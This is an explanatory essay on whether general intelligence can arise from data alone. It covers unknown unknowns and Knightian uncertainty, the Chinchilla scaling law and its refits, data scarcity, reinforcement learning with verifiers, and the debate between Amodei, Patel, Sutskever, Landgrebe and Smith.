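# Unknown unknowns and whether general intelligence can come from data alone

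## What "unknown unknowns", "data alone" and "general intelligence" mean

Most artificial intelligence today uses machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself until it reproduces the patterns in a large set of examples. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether this process can produce general intelligence, which is roughly the range of ability that a person has. Some think it can, given enough data and computing power. Others think no amount of data is enough, because much of what happens in the world is unforeseeable, goes unrecorded, or is hard to model from records. Many people take a position in between and think a system could get the missing data by acting in the world.

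A self-driving car comes up behind a trailer carrying traffic lights to a building site. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the rare situations in which self-driving cars falter and people do not. A human driver who has never seen such a load understands it at once. The car's training data included a great many traffic lights, but nearly all of them stood at junctions and applied to the traffic in front of them. Engineers can fix this case by adding pictures of loaded trailers to the data, but then they have to think of the next one, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road, which is also on the list. The dispute is over whether such cases ever run out, or whether a system trained on enough of them can handle new ones without engineers having to anticipate them.

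### Known and unknown

Engineers were already using the phrase "unknown unknowns" in the 1950s, but it became famous in 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, said it at a news briefing. The words "known" and "unknown" can be paired in four ways, and roulette can illustrate each one.

| | Meaning | At the roulette table |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | A fact that a person has and knows she has | The wheel has a pocket numbered 17 |
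| Known unknown | A gap she is aware of, with possible answers she can list | Where the ball will land next |
| Unknown known | Something she knows how to do or judge without being able to state it | The croupier's feel for how hard to spin the ball |
| Unknown unknown | A possibility that has not occurred to her | The pocket 00, if she has only ever heard of European wheels |

The example of 00 in roulette comes from Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. A European wheel has the numbers 0 to 36, and an American wheel also has 00. A player at an American table who knows only the European wheel will give each of its 37 numbers a one in 37 chance. Her probabilities add up to one, but they leave out 00, and the others are slightly too high because the true chance of each number is one in 38. An unknown unknown can therefore distort the probabilities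 a person gives to the outcomes she does know about.

The croupier, however, knows about 00. An unknown unknown is always unknown to somebody, and for AI it matters a great deal who that is. The trailer of traffic lights surprised the car but hardly anyone else, so people could have supplied the missing knowledge. When something surprises everybody, nobody has that knowledge to supply.

Faulkner and colleagues use the term more strictly than most. They reserve "unknown unknown" for a gap that a person is entirely unaware of, so that she isn't even asking the question. They call the 00 an "unimagined possibility", which is attached to a question she is asking. Lehman and colleagues use one name for both, which is good enough for most arguments about AI. Possibilities that a person has considered and wrongly ruled out are still worth distinguishing from both. For centuries, Europeans used black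 swans as a byword for the impossible, until a Dutch expedition found some in Western Australia in the late 1600s.

That last distinction answers an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who asked on Econlib (2008) what probability "don't know that you don't know" corresponds to. If it is zero, then a person who sees the event happen should conclude that she is deluded, because no evidence could change her mind about an event she gave no chance at all. This describes a player who knows about both kinds of wheel, is certain that she is at a European one, and sees the ball drop into 00. But a player who has never heard of 00 gave it no probability, not even zero, so when she sees it she can ask what it is and learn something.

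### Risk, uncertainty and the wheel

Economists had drawn a related distinction long before. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with insurance. He reserved "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can assemble such a group. An insurer can pool ten thousand houses and turn the chance of fire into a fairly steady annual cost, but a manufacturer with an unprecedented product has no similar ventures to pool. Knight wrote that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all", and he attributed business profit to the unmeasurable kind.

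John Maynard Keynes argued in the same year that many probabilities have no numerical value. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave some often-quoted examples. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. But he saw no basis for calculating probabilities about a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, and wrote, "We simply do not know."

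Knightian uncertainty and unknown unknowns overlap but are not the same, though the AI literature often treats them as near equivalents. Anybody in 1937 could name a European war as a possibility without being able to assign it a probability. Faulkner and colleagues go through Keynes's examples one at a time and find that nearly all of them are like this, with obvious possible outcomes. The clearest exception is the position of wealthy people in 1970, which is open-ended enough to include developments that no one in 1937 had imagined. Knight's uncertainty is also mostly about the value of someone's judgment, and he adds events "unexpected by any one" only for completeness.

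The standard example of a pure unknown unknown is the wheel. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, observe that before the wheel existed nobody could have discussed the probability of its invention: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Assigning a probability to an event requires describing it, and anyone who can describe a disc turning on an axle has already invented the wheel. In *Radical uncertainty*, Kay contrasts this with the coronavirus pandemic. He and King had written that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, so that kind of event was foreseeable. Kay still thinks it makes no sense to ask for the probability of an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019.

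Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist, ignored Knight's distinction because he did not believe that it was valid: "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." His remark draws on an argument about betting that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti began and others elaborated. Suppose a woman will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.20 and pays out a dollar whatever the weather. To avoid being exploited this way by any set of bets, she must act as though she had a consistent set of probabilities.

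Kay replies that sensible people do not bet on most things. The argument applies only to someone who has to take one side of every bet, and real people can say "I don't know" and decline. A second reply comes from Friedman's own tradition. Leonard Savage, who built the standard version of the theory, confined it to what he called a small world, where a person can think through in advance every piece of news that might reach her. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Savage used two proverbs, repeated in *Making decisions in large worlds*, to explain that a world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if it has bridges that you cannot cross until you come to them.

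Friedman may also have conceded more than he meant to, because he speaks of every *conceivable* event, and the wheel was not conceivable before its invention. A defender can still say that a prudent person sets aside some probability, perhaps 5 per cent, for "something I haven't thought of". This is good advice because it guards against overconfidence, but it tells her next to nothing about what the something will be or how to prepare for it. Lehman and colleagues ask what basis a caveman would have for estimating the year in which somebody invents the graphics chip. He could name a year, but it would not be a real estimate. For an economist who wants a tidy model of investors, treating people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event may do no harm. An engineer building a machine has to decide which events it will represent, so the omissions matter.

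### How a model learns from examples

Suppose engineers want a program that looks at a picture and reports whether a traffic light ahead is red. They collect *n* pictures, x₁ to xₙ, and people label them with the right answers, y₁ to yₙ. The model is a function *f* with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. A loss, L(f(x), y), measures how wrong an answer is: in the simplest version, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training changes the adjustable numbers so as to push down the average loss on the collected examples, which statisticians call the **empirical risk**:

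R̂(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Low loss on those pictures is only a means to an end, since the engineers already have the answers to them. They care about the pictures that the car will meet on the road. So they suppose that some distribution *P*, a pattern of probabilities, governs all the pictures and answers that could turn up, and they define the **true risk** as the average loss over the whole of it:

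R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

The E stands for expected value, an average that weights each case by its probability. Nobody can compute R, because P is unknown. Engineers estimate R by measuring the loss on labelled pictures kept out of training.

The estimate is sound only if the training pictures, the held-back pictures and the pictures on the road all come from the same P. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019) describes the usual practice, in which the training set and the test set are samples from a single distribution and grow more alike as they get larger. Standard theory assumes that the data met in use also come from that distribution.

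Suppose one road picture in a million contains a trailer full of traffic lights. A collection of a thousand pictures will almost certainly contain none. A model that gets every such picture wrong adds only one millionth to its true risk, too little to notice in the average. But these trailers are part of P, and a big enough collection will include them. Now suppose that next year a city brings in a kind of signal that did not exist when the engineers collected their data. P gave that signal no probability, so the true risk under P is the same whether the model handles it well or disastrously. The car is now driving under a new distribution, a change called distribution shift, and a low R under the old distribution does not guarantee a low risk under the new one.

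Large language models start with the same procedure, applied to text. In pre-training, a model goes through an enormous archive of writing and predicts the next word or fragment of a word at each point. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. No one needs to label the text, because it already contains the answers. The model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible string of words, including a description of an uninvented machine, so in a formal sense it does what Friedman said people do. This doesn't show that the probability is any good for something unlike all the text in the archive.

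In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, gets a score, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The system produces much of its own training data this way. The score can come from a person or from a verifier, a program that checks success, for instance by running code to see if it passes its tests. Developers of the leading models use both pre-training and reinforcement learning, usually in that order.

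### Three senses of "data alone"

People start to misunderstand one another over the phrase "data alone". "Alone" is the easier half, and means that no one writes in the knowledge by hand. Everyone accepts that there is a learning algorithm and that engineers choose the model's structure and loss. "Data" can mean at least three things.

- **Archive data** is a fixed store of existing text, images and other records.
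- **Recorded data** is anything that somebody could observe and store, including readings from sensors not yet built.
- **Generated data** is what a system produces for itself by attempting tasks, running experiments or otherwise acting.

Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a new molecule will damage the human liver. The archive is every paper and patient file that now exists, and recorded data would add readings from instruments on every patient in every hospital. She may reasonably say that neither contains the answer, because no patient has taken the molecule, and still expect a machine that could run its own trials to find out. She can consistently deny that data alone is enough in the first two senses and affirm it in the third, which includes the results of the machine's own trials.

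People disagree in the same ways about whether general intelligence can come from data alone. One person thinks that text leaves out weight, friction and balance, but that years of video and touch readings would supply them, so she thinks new recordings could be enough, though the existing archive is not. Another thinks that even perfect recordings of other people riding bicycles leave out what a rider learns by falling off, and that only generated data could be enough.

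The answers constrain each other. If the archive is enough, so is any larger store that contains it, and so is a system that can both read the archive and act. Someone who denies that generated data is enough must therefore also deny it of every smaller store it contains, including the archive, which makes this the most sweeping sceptical position. The boldest claim on the other side is that the archive is enough. Evidence against that claim, such as a language model failing at something that no text describes, does not count against the weaker claim that generated data is enough.

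### What counts as general intelligence

In this dispute, general intelligence means the ability to learn and perform well across the range of tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar tasks are the main difficulty. A system might do well on a wide range of tasks because its data covered each of them, and from outside it would look much like a system that could learn any of them from scratch.

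François Chollet, an AI researcher, built his definition around this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its starting knowledge (its priors), how much experience it had, and how different the tasks were from that experience. Skill alone does not count, since a developer with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill. If one student needs ten worked examples to learn a kind of puzzle and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure, even if they end with the same marks. Chollet also holds that a fair test of general AI compares it with human intelligence, with both starting from similar knowledge. He based the ARC puzzle tests on this definition.

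*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, paraphrases a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system can learn a new skill or adapt to an environment "that you did not anticipate". This amounts to adapting to unknown unknowns. One speaker doubts that the definition covers everything people mean by intelligence, but agrees that learning quickly is certainly a sign of it. That seems about right, since a surgeon's skill is worth having however long it took to acquire.

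The question about data depends on how general intelligence is defined. If it means doing well on the tasks that people do, then data covering a very wide range of tasks might be enough, and the argument is about whether anyone can collect it. On Chollet's definition, coverage is irrelevant, and the question is whether training on data can produce a system that needs little further data when it meets something new. Neither definition requires foresight that people lack. Nobody predicted the wheel, but once somebody had made one, other people could see what it was for and build a cart. A machine with general intelligence would have to be able to do at least that.

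### Three ways data can fall short

"The data doesn't cover it" can describe quite different troubles, and they call for different remedies. Medicine again has an example of each.

The missing information may never have been recorded. No file describes what an untested molecule does to a liver, and much ordinary bedside skill is never written down. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Better instruments may capture the bedside skill, but someone has to run a trial to learn what the molecule does.

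The world may have changed since the data were collected. Records from decades ago show an antibiotic curing an infection that now resists it, because the bacteria have evolved. Those records were accurate and may have been complete. In the terms used above, another distribution has replaced P, and the remedy is to keep collecting fresh data for as long as the change continues. Data on a change that nobody has imagined can't be collected ahead of time.

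The record may also fit several explanations. Suppose hospital files show that patients who received a certain drug died more often than those who did not. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it mainly to patients who were already the sickest. Models built on either explanation can predict the files equally well, with the same empirical risk and even the same true risk, as long as doctors keep prescribing as before. The models' predictions differ only for what would happen if doctors prescribed differently. Ten times as many files of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, but a trial that assigns the drug at random could.

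## The case that more data and computing power will suffice

People who expect data to be enough accept that records have gaps, that the world changes and that more than one explanation can fit the same data. They think a large enough model, trained on varied enough data, will learn to cope with these problems, as an experienced doctor copes with a patient unlike any in the textbook. They base this partly on the history of AI and partly on an argument about what it takes to predict text well.

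### The bitter lesson

In 1997 a computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. The result dismayed many researchers who had spent years trying to give programs a human player's understanding of chess. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that rely on search or learning. Twenty years after Kasparov's defeat, Go programs won by combining search with practice against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from examples replaced methods that engineers had designed around edges and simple shapes.

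Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees one pattern in all of these cases. Building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but then progress stalls. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it eventually do better. He names two such methods, search and learning, and concludes that researchers should build in only the ability to "discover like we can", rather than what people have already discovered.

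Sutton's lesson generalises from a handful of fields, all chosen after their results were known. It also supports the case for more computing power more directly than the case for more text, because the Go programs generated much of their own training data by playing themselves. Sutton could therefore later criticise language models without giving up the lesson.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen (2020) made the case for language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but when a user typed in a few examples of a task, such as unscrambling anagrams, GPT-3 would often do the task correctly with no special training. Branwen called this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and was struck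 that nobody had designed GPT-3 to do it.

He distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, once engineers have a network design that keeps improving as it grows, they can simply train larger copies on varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. In the weak version, which he attributed to Google's DeepMind laboratory, general intelligence will take enormous computing power, but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

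The strong version of the argument depends on the variety of the data as well as its size. Branwen describes video game experiments in which programs that practised on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others. With thousands of levels, they began to succeed on levels they had never seen, because learning a general way to play had become easier than learning each level separately.

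Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar account of language models in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve its predictions of other writing. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and generalised much better. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, doing a rough version of linear regression on numbers it had never seen.

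Amodei says he has held the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". On this view, clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that stays useful at any scale, and some engineering to keep the calculations stable. He puts the chance of his "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent.

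If Branwen and Amodei are right, engineers do not need to anticipate the trailer loaded with traffic lights, or the next oddity. For a system trained on enough different oddities, learning what traffic lights are for will be easier than storing a separate rule for each picture.

### Why predicting text might require understanding

Suppose a model's training data is full of sums from receipts, homework and company accounts. The model can predict the digits after an equals sign by memorising examples, and Branwen thinks networks start this way because a table of sums is easier to learn than a method of adding. But there are a million ways to add two numbers below a thousand, and a trillion ways to add two numbers below a million. A table covering them all would be enormous, and a smaller table would miss most new sums. With enough data, adding becomes the most compact way to predict the digits.

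Branwen extends this to everything that people write about. Human writing depends on logic, on causes and effects, and on what people believe about one another, so a model can keep improving its predictions only by learning these too. He measures this progress in bits per character, a measure of how poorly the model predicts each character. A random guesser scores 8 bits. Learning that *e* is common and *z* is rare lowers the score to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense, while people score around 0.7.

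Most of what we would call intelligence comes late in this process and barely improves the score. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", the pronoun should be "she", a difference of one letter. A model that always got such pronouns right would gain less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed. Tracking whether a character in a story is alive or dead would add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen therefore holds that the last small gains in prediction require the deepest understanding, and that only true understanding would make prediction perfect.

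The argument is about the knowledge that perfect prediction would require. Ray Solomonoff proved an exact theorem about one perfect predictor, which no computer can fully run. The argument does not establish that training will produce anything close to such a predictor. Branwen lists several ways training could fall short. The subtle parts of language might need more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He thought GPT-3 had largely answered these doubts, but he wrote "I don't know" when he asked what a model with a further 30 per cent less error could do.

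Perfect prediction also teaches a model only what affects the text. A model could predict the hospital files described earlier perfectly without knowing which explanation of the deaths was right. It could learn more from a large archive, which also includes reports of randomised trials and textbooks on how doctors prescribe, but the archive can settle the question only if somebody has already run the trial or a similar one.

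### The Chinchilla formula

The hypothesis rests largely on how regularly models improve. As developers increase model size, data and computing power, prediction error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, which looks like a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reports predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4.

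The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They described the results with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty for poor predictions. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text, a token being a word or a fragment of one. E is a floor. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The term with N is the penalty for using a model of limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as the model grows, since a large enough network can in principle approximate almost any function. The term with D is the penalty for having seen a limited amount of text. With the numbers that the team fitted,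 the formula becomes:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model size and amount of data, the formula gives 0.083 for the model term and 0.163 for the data term, which brings the predicted total loss to about 1.94. Each doubling of the data multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, so the first doubling lowers it to 0.134. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much.

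Most of the loss is the floor, so doubling the data reduces the total by only 1.5 per cent. Chinchilla gives the correct next token a typical probability of 14.4 per cent. Doubling the data would raise this to 14.8 per cent, and a perfect predictor would reach 18.5 per cent. If Branwen is right about the last bits, the small gap between 14.4 and 18.5 per cent represents a great deal of intelligence.

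The formula proved useful in practice. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as its earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and about four times as much text. On a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent.

The fitted numbers are less reliable than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 of the original results off a published chart, refitted the formula to them and got different numbers. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published numbers worse.

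| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Data exponent | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Cut in the data term from doubling the data | 18% | 22% |
| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The two versions give nearly the same estimate of how well Chinchilla predicts text, but different estimates of how much it could improve. How far more data could take a model depends on the floor, the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and this is one of the numbers that differ most between the two versions.

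Other work gives similar reasons for caution. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling studies and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce the fit. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats the laws as a way to divide scarce computing power between model size and data. It discusses plentiful and limited data separately and calls fitting the laws to real training runs tricky. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that researchers calibrated the usual formulas for models that have plenty of text and read it only once. Developers who are running short of text are in a different situation.

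### What the floor leaves out

Hoffmann and colleagues define the floor as the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on the whole distribution behind the training text, which is the *P* of the previous section. A model at the floor would know every regularity in *P*, but we could not infer from the formula how it would handle anything outside *P*.

A model with the lowest possible prediction error on everything written up to 2018 might reason well about the coronavirus pandemic from what it knows about influenza and quarantine, or it might go badly wrong. Either result would be consistent with the scaling law. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on experience of training models, similarly treats pre-trained models as approximations of the distribution of their data.

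The DeepMind team repeated part of its analysis on web text alone and on computer code alone, and found nearly the same best balance between model size and data. This suggests that the form of the law holds for many kinds of text, but it is not evidence that a model trained on one kind will do well on another.

People who hold the scaling view therefore rely on a second regularity, which is that models with lower loss also tend to be better at tasks nobody trained them for. GPT-3's performance on anagrams and Chinchilla's on exams are both evidence of this. But no formula predicts which new abilities a given fall in loss will bring, so OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss more confidently than anyone could forecast its abilities.

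### Better data or better models

Scaling laws count every token equally, whether it comes from a good textbook or from spam. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much the choice of text matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. Because the collections differed, they could not compare prediction errors fairly, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

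At the largest computing budget tested, a developer using the 2019 text would have needed 12.0 times as much computing power to match the score reached with the 2025 text. The improvement from the newer recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much computing power. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a new recipe could work without new text.

Most of this gain must have come from choosing better text, and probably little of it came from having more. The largest training budget was 10^19 arithmetic operations. By Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model trained on about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection already held about 9 billion. That collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, while the 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a trained program to pick out text likely to improve a model.

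People put a lot of judgment into choosing training text, which complicates the bitter lesson a little. But computing power can also be used to make those choices. According to Patel and Han, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has remarked that automated researchers could improve the selection by training models on different sets of text and keeping whichever works best.

Training Gopher took more than 50,000 times as much computing power as the experiment's largest budget, and Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models. A large model can learn from useful text even while absorbing almost everything else, whereas a small one has little capacity to spare for bad text. They also think the 3.7 figure understates the value of better recipes, because their main contribution was to make very large training runs possible.

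### Running out of text

The obvious objection is that the supply of human writing is limited. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a possible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. According to Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, leading models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which already reaches that range.

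Developers could reach this limit soon under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so each would need about 100 trillion tokens. A model four times as large would need 400 trillion, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total available. Developers can train models on the same text repeatedly, but Patel and Han say that dozens of passes through a small, carefully chosen collection work less well than one pass through a larger, more varied one.

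One reply is that models can write text for other models to learn from, known as synthetic data. A model can turn a dense article into questions and answers, or rewrite a clumsy explanation clearly, which can help a student model learn what the archive already contains. It is harder to see how synthetic data could supply facts that the archive lacks, such as what an untested molecule does to the liver. Patel and Han say that all the leading laboratories use synthetic data, but they did not test whether it can extend a collection without hurting performance. If it cannot, they think the main source of pre-training progress will run out.

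### Turning computing power into data

Reinforcement learning with a verifier is a stronger reply, because it can produce correct answers that nobody has written down. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. The model writes hundreds or thousands of randomly varied attempts, and the verifier runs each one on test lists and checks whether the numbers come out in order. Training then reinforces the attempts that pass. The improved model can go on to harder tasks, so developers can turn computing power into new training data for as long as they have tasks to set.

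The model must have some chance of succeeding at the start. If one attempt in a thousand works, a batch of a thousand attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one success. If one attempt in a billion works, that chance falls to about one in a million, and the model will almost certainly have nothing to learn from. Patel says this is why laboratories also pay for huge numbers of expert examples. Lawyers write sample merger documents, and specialists convert old documents into polished Word files, with hundreds of experts working on each skill. So people still supply part of the data, even when a verifier checks the model's attempts.

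Amodei says that the gains from reinforcement learning are as regular as those from pre-training. Scores in mathematics contests and on many other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of the training time, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same amount to the score.

Verifiers work best where people know all the rules. A computer can check a move in Go, a mathematical proof written in a formal language, or a program with a clear specification, and AI systems have begun to prove new theorems with such checks. No program can check whether a new molecule damages the liver. That requires a trial, which takes months however much computing power the laboratory has. Some tasks have no quick check at all. Amodei gives the examples of planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel, and calls these tasks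 his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty".

A verifier also tests only what its author thought of testing. If none of the test lists includes the same number twice, a program that deletes repeated numbers will pass every time, and training will reinforce the mistake. Unknown unknowns can therefore enter training through the verifier as well as the archive.

Amodei expects skills learned on tasks whose results can be verified to spread to tasks whose results can't, and says Anthropic already sees a good deal of this. Patel is less sure, and asks why companies build special exercises to teach models Slack or a particular piece of software if models generalise so well. Amodei replies that the aim is to make training broad enough for general skill to appear, as it did between GPT-1 and GPT-2, rather than to cover every skill.

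### The gap between people and models

People learn language from a tiny fraction of the data that models use. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen 50,000 times as much, and one trained on 200 trillion has seen a million times as much. Similarly, a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if all sixteen years of the teenager's experience of the physical world count as training, companies such as Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

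Defenders of scaling often say that this is unfair to the models, because evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for humans. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution cannot have stored that much learned knowledge in our genes. He thinks evolution gave us a good learning procedure instead, and that each person learns the rest within a lifetime.

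Another defence is that people also learn from sight, sound and touch, which might add up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anybody else. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on reading and sign language learn enough from far fewer than 200 million tokens.

A larger model needs less data to reach the same loss, but under the Chinchilla formula this closes only a small part of the gap. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget in the best way, the model term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no model term, so its data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total loss. Because the data term varies as D^−0.28, the developer could then use about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this up to ten, and the numbers from Besiroglu and colleagues give about seven. All of these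 are far below 50,000, and Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

Amodei accepts that the difference is real and calls it a "genuine puzzle", but doubts that it matters. He places pre-training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, since a model starts from random numbers and a baby's brain does not. He thinks it is fairer to compare a person learning something new with a trained model learning a task from its prompt, which can run to a million tokens. He says models are very good at this. Patel replies that models should then be able to learn a new programming language from a book, as an experienced programmer can, without a hundred experts to write examples.

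Patel himself also gives an economic answer. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would be a terrible investment. A model that does so can then serve billions of sessions, so its developer can afford to be extremely wasteful in training it. This answer is enough if general intelligence means doing well across the tasks that people do, at least where those tasks are common enough to train for. But Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, and on that definition the gap in data between models and people is close to a direct measure of what the models lack, although a test on his terms would compare a trained model with an educated adult.

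### Sutskever's change of view

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped make scaling the dominant strategy. Branwen quotes him as saying that the field already had the ideas but lacked enough data, enough computing power and the "conviction" that mixing them would work.

Sutskever now says that the "age of scaling" is giving way to an "age of research", according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. The article describes researchers who think that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient of intelligence that training on text cannot reproduce. Some blame the design of language models, others blame how developers train them, and a handful have left leading companies to build something else. In Branwen's terms, Sutskever has moved from the strong scaling hypothesis towards the weak one, in which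 computing power is essential but somebody still has to find the right algorithm.

Sutton's history gives some reason to doubt this, because researchers in chess, speech and vision were also sure that their programs lacked a special ingredient. Amodei says he has seen very little since 2017 that goes against his hypothesis. But the growth of the last several years also depended on research. Patel and Han credit new designs with keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, and developers had to work out how to add reinforcement learning to models that had only learned to predict text. Amodei counts advances like these as part of scaling and expects more of them to be enough, whereas Sutskever thinks the field has to return to looking for new ideas.

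## The case that complex systems cannot be modelled from data

Amodei and Sutskever disagree about whether general intelligence will need new ideas, but both expect computers to reach it. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think that no computer ever will. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), they argue that human intelligence comes from a kind of system that mathematics cannot describe well enough for anyone to reproduce it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reply to people who think that theory or recent progress has refuted their argument.

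Their argument does not depend on how much data a machine has or where the data came from, so they deny that data is enough in any of the three senses (archive, recorded or generated). They are not against AI in general. Landgrebe's company sells it, and the book praises programs that translate text, recognise images or play Go, where the rules are fixed. But they say that nobody will ever build a machine with the general abilities of a crow.

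### The argument, premise by premise

Landgrebe and Smith define artificial general intelligence as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. Slightly shortened, the steps in the book's foreword are:

- **A1.** General AI needs an intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
- **A2.** The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
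- **B1.** To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour.
- **B2.** It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
- **B3.** The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
- **C.** Therefore general AI is impossible.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. B2 is weaker than it may sound, because the book requires only a model that is "adequate and synoptic". A model is synoptic if an engineer could use it to build or imitate the system, and adequate if its errors do not matter for the purpose. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they compare a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures some of the weather.

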